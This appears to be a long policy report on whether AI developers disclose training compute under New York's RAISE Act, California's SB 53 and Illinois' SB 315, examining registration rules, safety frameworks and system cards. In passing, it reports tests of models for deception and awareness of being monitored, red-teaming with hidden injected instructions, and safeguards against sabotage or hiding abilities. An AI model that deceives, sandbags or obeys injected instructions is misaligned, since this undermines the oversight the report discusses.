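The main addition is a registration duty for large frontier developers. The codified section, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the cost of administering the act. The statement must give:

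1. The developer's identity and every name under which it does business
2. The address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
3. Its owners
4. A main contact and two substitutes, with their contact information

Under the ownership item, a privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so within the past five years. A company with a publicly traded parent must name only those who own at least half of the developer. Nothing on the list concerns models, so a developer does not have to say how many frontier models it has, what it calls them or how much compute it used.

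The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes ownership or the reported information changes materially. Because the four reported items do not include the developer's models, a developer that had trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations could train another with 10^27 without having to update the statement.

The office can require more than these four items, because the act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". It can also make rules that add reporting or publication duties. If the office required developers to report training compute, the public would not necessarily see the figure. The act requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact information, but does not require it to publish the statements. The act's specific exemptions from the public records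 law do not mention disclosure statements, so someone could request one. The developer would probably argue that any compute figure in it was a trade secret.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the act allows it in addition to other penalties. The penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The act never defines that term, but the legislature presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

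### What a place on the list shows

If the law required a company to file, the company meets three conditions. It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the preceding calendar year. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to exceed that amount. It also develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in New York.

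The list will not show which model brought a company under the act, when the company trained it or how far above the threshold it is. Entries could look the same for a company that trained a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations two years ago, one that has just released a model trained with 10^27, and one that started a large training run last week and has released nothing above the threshold.

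This limits how much the list can improve an outside estimate. Suppose analysts estimate that a company's largest known model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, with a factor of ten either way. If the company appears on the list, either that model exceeds the 10^26 threshold or the company is now training a larger one that does. To conclude that the known model exceeds the threshold, analysts would need evidence that the company had no other large run under way.

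The date a company joins the list may be more informative than its presence there. The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so companies that qualify through revenue growth should tend to join early in the year. A company that joins in August is more likely to have begun a training run large enough to qualify, although it could also have started operating in New York or filed late. The act does not require the office to publish filing dates, so readers would have to save copies of the list and compare them.

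A company's absence is less informative, because the company may have trained nothing above 10^26 operations, have too little revenue, have no frontier model in New York, or have broken the law.

The list should still be better evidence that a company has crossed the threshold than a published safety framework is. Developers published frameworks voluntarily before either law existed, but registering makes a company liable for a share of the office's costs, which gives companies below the threshold a reason to stay off the list. A company unsure of its own count might register as a precaution, which would weaken the inference somewhat.

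### DIGIT and its portal

The act assigns its administration to an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. That office is now the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment on 21 September 2026, that of Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, department staff were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were to join in the following weeks and months.

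DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to the department and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. To register, a developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it and submits the disclosure information, according to National Law Review's guide *New York RAISE Act*. The guide mentions no question about models or training compute.

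The same guide advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" that records how they classified each model and what they assumed about its computing. Such a memorandum would contain the figure that outsiders want, but the act does not require companies to write one or send it to the state.

The duty to publish the list also begins on 1 January 2027, but the act sets no date by which the list must appear. Bot Mutiny notes that neither the law nor the announcement of the portal identifies any covered company. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* both name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register. This is a safe guess, since both are among the largest developers, but it comes from press reports rather than an official list.

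New York has said little about how it will find companies that should have registered but did not. A spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement would work in such cases, The Paypers reports. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, that will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reported that the unit was hiring. Its hardest cases may be companies near the threshold. To show that such a company had to register, the unit would need evidence of how much compute the company had used or intended to use, and the act does not routinely give the state that evidence.

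The state has also set up the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists are to contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a public-private partnership in the state. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies a weakness in the plan: the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its tests could measure what a released model can do, but any estimate of training compute based on the results would have the same wide margins of error as anyone else's.

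### Illinois' SB 315

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers and Infobae both describe its requirements as similar to those of California's SB 53, but with added independent audits of safety compliance. Neither mentions a requirement to state training compute in company documents or audit findings.

Audits could still matter because they bring in someone from outside the company. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its safety framework may never need to know how large a training run was, unless the framework sets tests by compute. But to check whether the developer had published every required report under a definition like California's or New York's, the auditor would need the operation count for each model near the threshold. The public would see that count only if the auditor's published findings included it.

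## Compute in the published safety frameworks

Developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Early versions of Anthropic's framework tied safety testing to growth in training compute, which could have given outsiders a clue about scale. The current version has no such rule, and OpenAI's framework for SB 53 involves compute only through the legal definitions of the models it covers.

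xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have frameworks too, but the detailed comparison below is limited to OpenAI and Anthropic. Two reviews of the wider field suggest that precise commitments are scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would score 54%, three times the median. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, which still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Neither finding is specifically about compute, since a quantitative threshold can just as well be a test score.

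### The documents written for SB 53

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two documents, one to comply with the law and one to set out their own safety policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said in its announcement that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

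The announcement describes the compliance framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, with tiers for evaluating what models can do. A July 2026 description by Anthropic (2026) also lists harmful manipulation. Both apply the framework to "our frontier models" without naming any models or mentioning compute.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers frontier models as California defines them and models that EU law classes as posing systemic risk. It gives no compute figure of its own.

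The double scope makes the framework less useful as evidence of scale. The EU's default test is 10^25 operations and its regulator can consider other measures, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations or even less could fall under the framework without being a frontier model in California. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy, is not useful evidence of scale either, because OpenAI says the policy does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

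Once a model is covered, OpenAI does not use its compute to determine its capability tier or security measures. OpenAI evaluates the model before deployment and compares the results with tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological weapons, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A small, efficient model might reach that tier when a much larger one does not. The security measures include encrypting model weights, restricting access to them and screening staff.

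Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's voluntary policy lists the models it covers or states that any of them exceeded 10^26 operations. This leaves room for basic disagreement about what the law covers. The think tank Brookings wrote that no current foundation model met the threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. It also counted roughly five to eight companies as covered, though a company that has trained no frontier model is covered only if it has started training one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was within a factor of five of the threshold in 2023 and that Grok 4 was at five times the threshold, so Brookings was probably wrong about the models. Developers could have settled the question by listing their covered models, without disclosing any compute figures.

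### How an effective-compute trigger works

A framework can also use compute to schedule safety tests. The developer sets a multiple, such as four, and tests again when a new model exceeds the last fully tested one by that multiple. Anthropic applied its multiple to effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms:

effective-compute ratio = ratio of operations × gain in algorithmic efficiency

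If new training methods reach the same performance with half the operations, the gain in efficiency is two. Suppose that a developer's last tested model took 3 × 10^25 operations and its framework requires new tests at four times the effective compute. Three quite different models would meet the trigger exactly:

| Operations used for the new model | Gain in efficiency | Effective-compute ratio | Above 10^26 operations? |
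| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 (no change) | 4 | Yes |
| 6 × 10^25 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 3 × 10^25 | 4 | 4 | No |

If the developer announced that its new model had met the trigger, outsiders would learn that the ratio was at least four. They would not learn how much compute the new model used, or even whether it used more operations than the old one. To calculate a minimum number of operations, they would need an estimate for the earlier model and a limit on the gain in efficiency. For example, if they knew that the earlier model took 3 × 10^25 operations and that efficiency had at most doubled, they could infer that the new model took at least 6 × 10^25. They could not infer a maximum from the announcement, because a model with 40 times the effective compute would meet the same trigger.

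An announcement that a model had not met the trigger could be more informative. If the earlier model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the developer's methods have not become less efficient, the new model must have taken fewer than 8 × 10^25, which is below the legal threshold. The fact that a developer ran tests supports neither conclusion on its own, because the developer may have tested early or for another reason.

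A compute trigger lets a developer plan ahead, because it knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before the run begins. With a trigger based on capability, the developer has to do some testing to find out whether more testing is due. The drawback of a compute trigger is that the developer has to estimate the efficiency term by comparing old and new methods, and the estimate can vary with the tasks used for the comparison.

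### Anthropic's triggers from 2023 to 2026

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the main numbers from earlier versions.

| Version | When the policy called for new assessments | Other uses of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Four times the effective compute, or three months | A sixfold safety buffer; 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities |
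| 2.0, October 2024 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | Informal estimates of how further scaling would affect abilities |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, and extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | An illustration of what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean |

Under the sixfold buffer, tests had to give warning early enough that a model's effective compute could grow sixfold before the model reached a dangerous ability. New tests were due at every fourfold increase, so a model that passed would still have a 1.5-fold margin (six divided by four) at its next test.

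The 1% rule set how much effort Anthropic put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities before concluding that it lacks a particular one. If Anthropic had published the compute it used for elicitation under this rule, outsiders could have multiplied that figure by 100 to estimate training compute.

Anthropic found the numbers hard to work with. In a review of the policy's first year, published on its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict with its methods how abilities would change over that range, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly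 with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger but doubled the time interval from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. It also replaced the buffer and the 1% rule with general requirements, arguing that new research could make specific methods outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

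Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, has sections on a preliminary and a comprehensive assessment. In the preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model had passed the compute or time limit and therefore needed the comprehensive one. As far as the changelog shows, version 2.2 was still in place when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, includes neither section.

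The changelog refers readers to a separate post for the reasons behind version 3.0. The policy itself gives a general explanation, which is that AI is developing too quickly for Anthropic to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. This is a good reason to avoid fixing the content of tests, but a weaker reason to stop using compute to schedule them, since a developer can decide when to test before deciding what the tests will be.

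Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, sets a calendar schedule for risk reports. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, and any models used in-house that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used in-house poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically, so readers cannot infer anything definite about compute from the publication of an analysis. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

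The policy still mentions effective compute in a footnote to its threshold for automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly due to automation. To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, which increases effective compute ninefold. Two years of progress in one would then be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

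These numbers are hypothetical, but Anthropic needs real ones to apply the test. If progress speeds up, it must judge whether the cause was automation or something else, such as more staff or compute. It therefore needs to know how quickly its own use of compute is growing. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish that growth rate, which would help outsiders estimate the scale of each new model from that of the last.

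### When a modified model needs a new report

SB 53 lets each developer decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new transparency report. A developer could, for example, set the threshold at a 10% increase in compute. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then need a new report after another 1.2 × 10^25, and readers could infer something about the amount of extra training from a report issued for that reason.

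OpenAI's framework contains no rule of this kind and does not define "substantially modified". Its closest provision concerns models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says that it will update its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It gives three examples:

- further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities
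- new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk
- a serious incident

All three examples depend on ability or risk. If OpenAI increased a model's training compute by 20% and the model's abilities barely changed, the first example would not call for an updated report. A much smaller amount of reinforcement learning could call for one if it gave the model a new dangerous skill. Outsiders could therefore learn little from an updated report about the amount of training behind it.

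OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. Because OpenAI compares the model with its state at the last update, small changes can add up to a material one. But California requires the report by the time the developer deploys the modified model, so a six-monthly review could come too late.

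A third provision fits the Californian duty better. OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed, and use the results to decide whether its report needs updating. OpenAI could argue that this is how it identifies substantial modifications. But the framework weakens that argument by making these evaluations optional and not specifying how large a change would have to be.

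Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "significantly more capable" as the test for whether a newly deployed model needs its own risk analysis. This test does not determine whether a modified model needs a transparency report under SB 53, and Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of such laws in separate documents. When announcing its compliance framework, Anthropic recommended that a federal law require developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it did not propose a definition.

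### Redactions and confidential figures

OpenAI's framework has no marked redactions, but some of its descriptions are deliberately incomplete, such as the list of security measures that OpenAI calls "non-exhaustive". SB 53 does not require the company to justify omitting such details or a compute figure.

Anthropic's voluntary policy is more explicit about what the company may withhold. The policy itself has no marked redactions, but it sets rules for redacting the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under it. The permitted grounds include legal obligations, public safety, personal privacy and intellectual property. The intellectual property ground covers "technical details of our models and training methodologies", which is broad enough to include most of the training-scale checklist. Since July 2026, the policy has required Anthropic to acknowledge each redaction. The company also aims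 to give a brief reason for each one, but warns that the reason will often be very general.

Only a limited group sees the full reports. Anthropic must share the final, unredacted text with at least 200 employees. In some cases it must also give outside reviewers a version with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers publish their own assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable, but may not disclose confidential information. The policy's examples of such information include "model architecture, cost, or size".

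The training-scale checklist includes cost and size. Anthropic's policy does not state that risk reports contain either figure, but it shows that the company treats both as proprietary.

The rules for outside review are unlikely to make these figures public. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions about risk. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review. If Anthropic withheld only a model's training cost, it could reasonably argue that readers did not need the number to assess the risk, and that the report was therefore not significantly redacted.

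## System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

A safety framework covers all of a developer's models, while a system card describes one model or a small family, so a card is more likely to contain training figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was released with the model on 3 September. Neither the card nor the main text of the launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contains any of the eight figures on the training-scale checklist, even in relative terms. The claims below about missing information apply only to the text of these two documents, not to their charts or to other cards.

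### How OpenAI describes Astra's training

The card's passage on training has three short paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it explains in general terms that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer), try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The third is a note about test scores for older models. OpenAI names no data source and gives no cut-off date in this passage.

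OpenAI built one of its cybersecurity tests from software vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, all after Astra's "knowledge cutoff". The cutoff must therefore fall in June at the latest. This limits how recent the training text can be, but not how much of it there was.

The safety sections give more detail about methods. OpenAI changed the mix of pre-training data as part of its alignment work on Astra. It used a large set of examples to teach the model to apply the Model Spec, the company's rules for model behaviour, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training. It also trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to persuade a model to abandon its refusals or to hijack it with instructions hidden in third-party content. The training data for biology refusals included synthetic examples, examples from real use and mixtures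 of the two.

SB 53 leaves it unclear whether a compute total should include the operations used by GPT-Red and by the models that write synthetic examples, which makes a total harder to define. If OpenAI published a total for Astra, readers would need to know whether it included those operations.

### The checklist applied to Astra

The table lists the wording in the card that comes closest to each figure.

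| Checklist figure | In the card? | Closest wording | What the wording refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Absent | "200,000 A100e GPU-hours" | Testing the finished model's safeguards |
| Parameters | Absent | "any architectural changes" | A possible cause of a change in behaviour, which OpenAI considers unlikely |
| Training tokens | Absent | "diverse datasets" | The variety of the data |
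| Chips or chip-hours | Absent | "OpenAI first-party hardware" | The chips for which Astra wrote code in a test |
| Duration | Absent | "over the course of RL training" | When a behaviour became more common |
| Cost or energy | Absent | "significant compute cost" | Monitoring the model in use |
| Post-training share | Absent | "reinforcement learning" | A training method |
| Scale relative to an earlier model | Absent | "lower-cost alternative to Astra" | GPT-6 Sol, a later model in the family |

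The card gives precise figures on other matters. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of one kind of attack, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also revised the card since release, and the change log had six dated entries by 29 September. None of them adds a training figure, but one corrects health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

The card includes charts of how often Astra reasoned about being graded or monitored at different points in training. Charts like these often measure progress in training steps, but a reader could not calculate the compute from the number of steps without also knowing how many operations each step took.

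### Numbers that could pass for training figures

The 200,000 GPU-hours are the easiest figure to misread. "A100e" means the equivalent of Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, which performs at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Running at that peak throughout, the testing would have taken:

2 × 10^5 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 = 2.2 × 10^23 operations

That is about 0.2% of the legal threshold, and the real number of operations would have been lower, because generating text uses much less of a chip's capacity. OpenAI describes the figure as partial. It covers one portion of the automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards, and it counts only Astra's computing in that portion, not the attacking models'. Even a complete figure would not indicate how large the training run was, because a developer can test a model for any length of time after training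 ends.

Other figures in the card concern the training of other models. In one test, Astra had five hours and a single H100 to improve a small open model. The card lists the three models used as Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base, names that include their parameter counts in billions. Five hours on one H100 comes to at most 1.8 × 10^19 operations, less than a five-millionth of the threshold.

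Another test asked Astra to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, again on one H100. The score is the share of the baseline training time that the new method saves:

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it finishes in about 28% of the baseline time. This is not a reliable measure of relative training scale, because a shorter time could mean fewer operations or the same operations performed at higher utilisation. OpenAI cautions that the test does not show whether Astra could design and operate a frontier training run.

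The card also measures in several ways how much Astra could help with AI research. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05%) from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Strong results on such tests would make it harder to infer compute from ability. If models help researchers find better algorithms, a later model can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and if models write faster code for the chips, each chip can perform more operations per hour.

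The times in the card usually refer to tasks, not to the length of the training run. For example, Astra worked for 29 hours before it first broke into a test version of a web browser, and OpenAI ran some tests with simulated time budgets of up to a year.

One test result is weak evidence that Astra is a larger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no way to calculate how much larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how well the models solve competition mathematics without writing out their reasoning. It reports a time horizon, which reflects the difficulty of the problems a model can solve half the time. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, nearly nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. A model with more layers can do more work before it produces each token, so the difference could come from a larger model, but it could also come from better training. UK AISI also warned that Astra's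 estimate might be inflated if the model had seen some of the problems before.

### Capability scores and prices

In its launch post, OpenAI lists Astra at 61.2, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Astra scores 64.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%. Inferring compute from these scores would be guesswork. The index would suggest that the two OpenAI models are about the same size, while the science test would suggest that Astra is far larger. The gap between two models depends on which tasks the test contains and how close the older model was to the top score, as well as on how each developer used its compute.

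Price is also a poor guide to the number of parameters. OpenAI charges developers $10 per million tokens that Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes. The cost of producing a token depends on the number of active parameters, but the price also covers hardware, software, spare capacity and profit. OpenAI's price list also includes a "fast mode" that runs Astra at up to twice the speed for twice the price, presumably with the same number of parameters.

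### Which version a figure would describe

A published compute total would also have to specify which version of the model it covers. The card's training passage says that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched. A footnote in the launch post defines "GPT-5.6 Sol" as the version available to developers and in some products, and says that ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different version.

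These notes are meant to explain differences in test scores, but they also matter under SB 53, which counts later training toward a model's total compute. An update can therefore turn a model into a frontier model without a change of name. Anyone checking whether the developer had to publish a transparency report would need to know which version the compute figure described.

The card covers several versions of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with a version OpenAI calls "near-final." OpenAI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which is meant to answer requests that the released model would refuse. Some of these versions probably differ only slightly in compute, but a 1% difference can determine the legal status of a model very close to the threshold.

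### Whether the card is a transparency report

The text of the Astra card does not mention SB 53 or the 10^26 threshold, and OpenAI does not identify the card as the transparency report that California requires. Much of the content would fit such a report, since the card discusses at length OpenAI's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. But the text omits two of the seven basic items in the act, a list of the human languages Astra supports and contact details for the company. OpenAI could supply these elsewhere on its website.

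OpenAI's card presents its risk assessments under the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The card's text does not cite the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for SB 53, so a reader has to know about both frameworks to see how the card might fulfil the legal duty.

OpenAI's use of the phrase "frontier models" is not a reliable sign that its models meet the legal definition. An appendix that OpenAI added on 22 September describes Astra and GPT-6 Sol as "the most robust frontier models" on its tests of resistance to misuse. If OpenAI meant the term as California defines it, GPT-6 Sol took more than 10^26 operations to train. It probably did not, because it was comparing test results, and companies used the phrase loosely for their best models long before the act.

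The same appendix introduces GPT-6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model. On training, it states only that GPT-6 Sol and Luna use "the same types of data and training as GPT ...". That description could fit models of almost any size. Both models could be above the threshold, or OpenAI could have included them in the card without a legal duty to report on them.

Another appendix, from 29 September, covers "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. OpenAI describes changes to the software and instructions around the model and an extra set of safety tests, but does not mention further training of Astra for the product. If there was none, dots add nothing to Astra's training total, however much computing they use when customers run them.

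### What OpenAI says it withheld

OpenAI explains several gaps in the card. It withholds details of its scenarios for biological attacks because they might help an attacker. It leaves out the names of software in which Astra found vulnerabilities, to give the makers time to fix them. It also says its account of safeguards is a public summary of an internal report with details "not suitable for public disclosure".

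The card gives a rough reason for keeping an internal safeguards report private, but no reason for leaving out the size of Astra's training run. SB 53 does not require one, because OpenAI omitted the figure rather than redacting it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the card whether OpenAI considers Astra's compute a trade secret, a security matter or irrelevant to safety.

Outside evaluators are unlikely to supply the missing information. Apollo had three days for testing, with access to the model's chain of thought for two of them. Four private security companies tested the safeguards through an interface that showed which layer had blocked a request. This kind of access lets testers examine the model's behaviour in more depth than a customer could. The card does not describe any evaluator seeing training records or checking an operation count.

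### Statements outside the card

The most useful public facts about Astra's scale come from press reports: OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest training run, and the figure of more than 100,000 GPUs. Neither appears in the system card or the main text of the launch post, where OpenAI refers only to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

"Largest training run" is a relative measure, so it would count on the checklist if it were in the card. The phrase alone does not show that Astra is above the threshold. If "largest" refers to operations, Astra's training used more than GPT-4's, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is only about a fifth of the threshold. Setting a higher minimum for Astra would require a reliable figure for one of OpenAI's more recent models.

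A system card is also easier to check than a remark to reporters. OpenAI dates and describes its changes to the card, so readers can see what it has corrected. Remarks in news reports have no such record, and they tend to leave out definitions, such as whether "largest" refers to operations, chips or money.

### Other cards from 2026

OpenAI's cards and posts for other models make similar comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the company's February coding model as 25% faster than the previous one and as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The first claim is about how fast the finished model runs, which a company can improve with better software or more chips. The second is about who or what did the development work. A model could do half the engineering on its successor without adding to the successor's training total,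 unless its output became training data.

Anthropic's summaries rank its models by capability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, states that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, calls it the most capable "Sonnet-class" model but places it below the Opus and Mythos classes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

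Together, these statements rank Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 and no higher than Fable 5. This ranking may not match the models' order of size, even though Anthropic sorts its models into classes, because a newer model can outperform an older one with less compute if training methods have improved. The statements come from executive summaries, where a company would not normally put a parameter count, so they do not show whether the full cards contain one.

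The word "upgrade" doesn't specify how Anthropic made the new model, and the method affects how much compute counts under SB 53. If a developer continues training an existing model, the law counts the old operations as well as the new ones. For example, adding 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 9 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A model trained from scratch with 9.5 × 10^25 operations would be under the threshold, even though the developer used nearly five times as much compute for new training.

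A reader could easily mistake one kind of figure in the cards for another. In June, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the Opus 4.8 card. The limit concerns how much text the model could use on a task, not the size of its training set, which for a large model is trillions of tokens.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a commitment about models that exceed an earlier model's capabilities, to match the wording of the original promise. The commitment depends on capability, and as with OpenAI's use of the phrase, the added word does not show that Anthropic was applying California's definition.

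Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote for SB 53. The text of OpenAI's Astra card does not direct readers to such a framework. Anthropic's link does not show that the card is the transparency report or that either model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, since a developer can cite its framework in a card for any model. The card also links to a redacted risk report from August 2026, though Anthropic's policy lets the company withhold technical details of its models from such reports.

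### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this is the first model OpenAI has treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI also treated the model as High in biology, but not in AI self-improvement.

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the act. According to Fortune (2026), the group cited OpenAI's safety framework, which requires models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

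OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. The Midas Project considered the cyber rating sufficient to require them.

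The disagreement is about the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements, but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Ambiguous wording could therefore help OpenAI defend itself against a charge of misleading the public without settling whether it had followed the framework.

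If the explanation in the safety report narrowed the framework's requirement, it may have been a material change that OpenAI had to publish and justify within 30 days. OpenAI did not need to do anything more if the explanation only clarified what the framework already meant. Which case applies depends on what the original text required, which is disputed.

The argument was about safeguards, but the accusation probably holds only if GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the training of its base model, because the framework that the act requires concerns the developer's frontier models. If the Attorney General brought a case, the state would probably have to establish the training total before a court considered what the framework required.

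## Model cards from Google, Meta and xAI

Google names the type of training chip in its Gemini model cards, a detail missing from OpenAI's Astra card. The Gemini 3 cards that describe the hardware omit the number of chips. Meta has published a ratio comparing its new training methods with those used for its earlier model, Llama 4. For xAI, the best-known figure is Epoch AI's outside estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4. Of these three, only Google's statement comes from the kind of document that could serve as a transparency report under SB 53.

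### The chips behind Gemini 3

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) about six weeks before SB 53 took effect. It still matters because the cards for the 2026 Gemini 3 models refer back to it. Google writes that it trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), using JAX and ML Pathways software. The card contains none of the eight figures on the training-scale checklist.

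| Checklist figure | In the card? | Closest wording | What the wording refers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Absent | "massive computations involved in training LLMs" | The purpose of TPUs in general |
| Parameters | Absent | "a subset of model parameters per input token" | How sparse models work |
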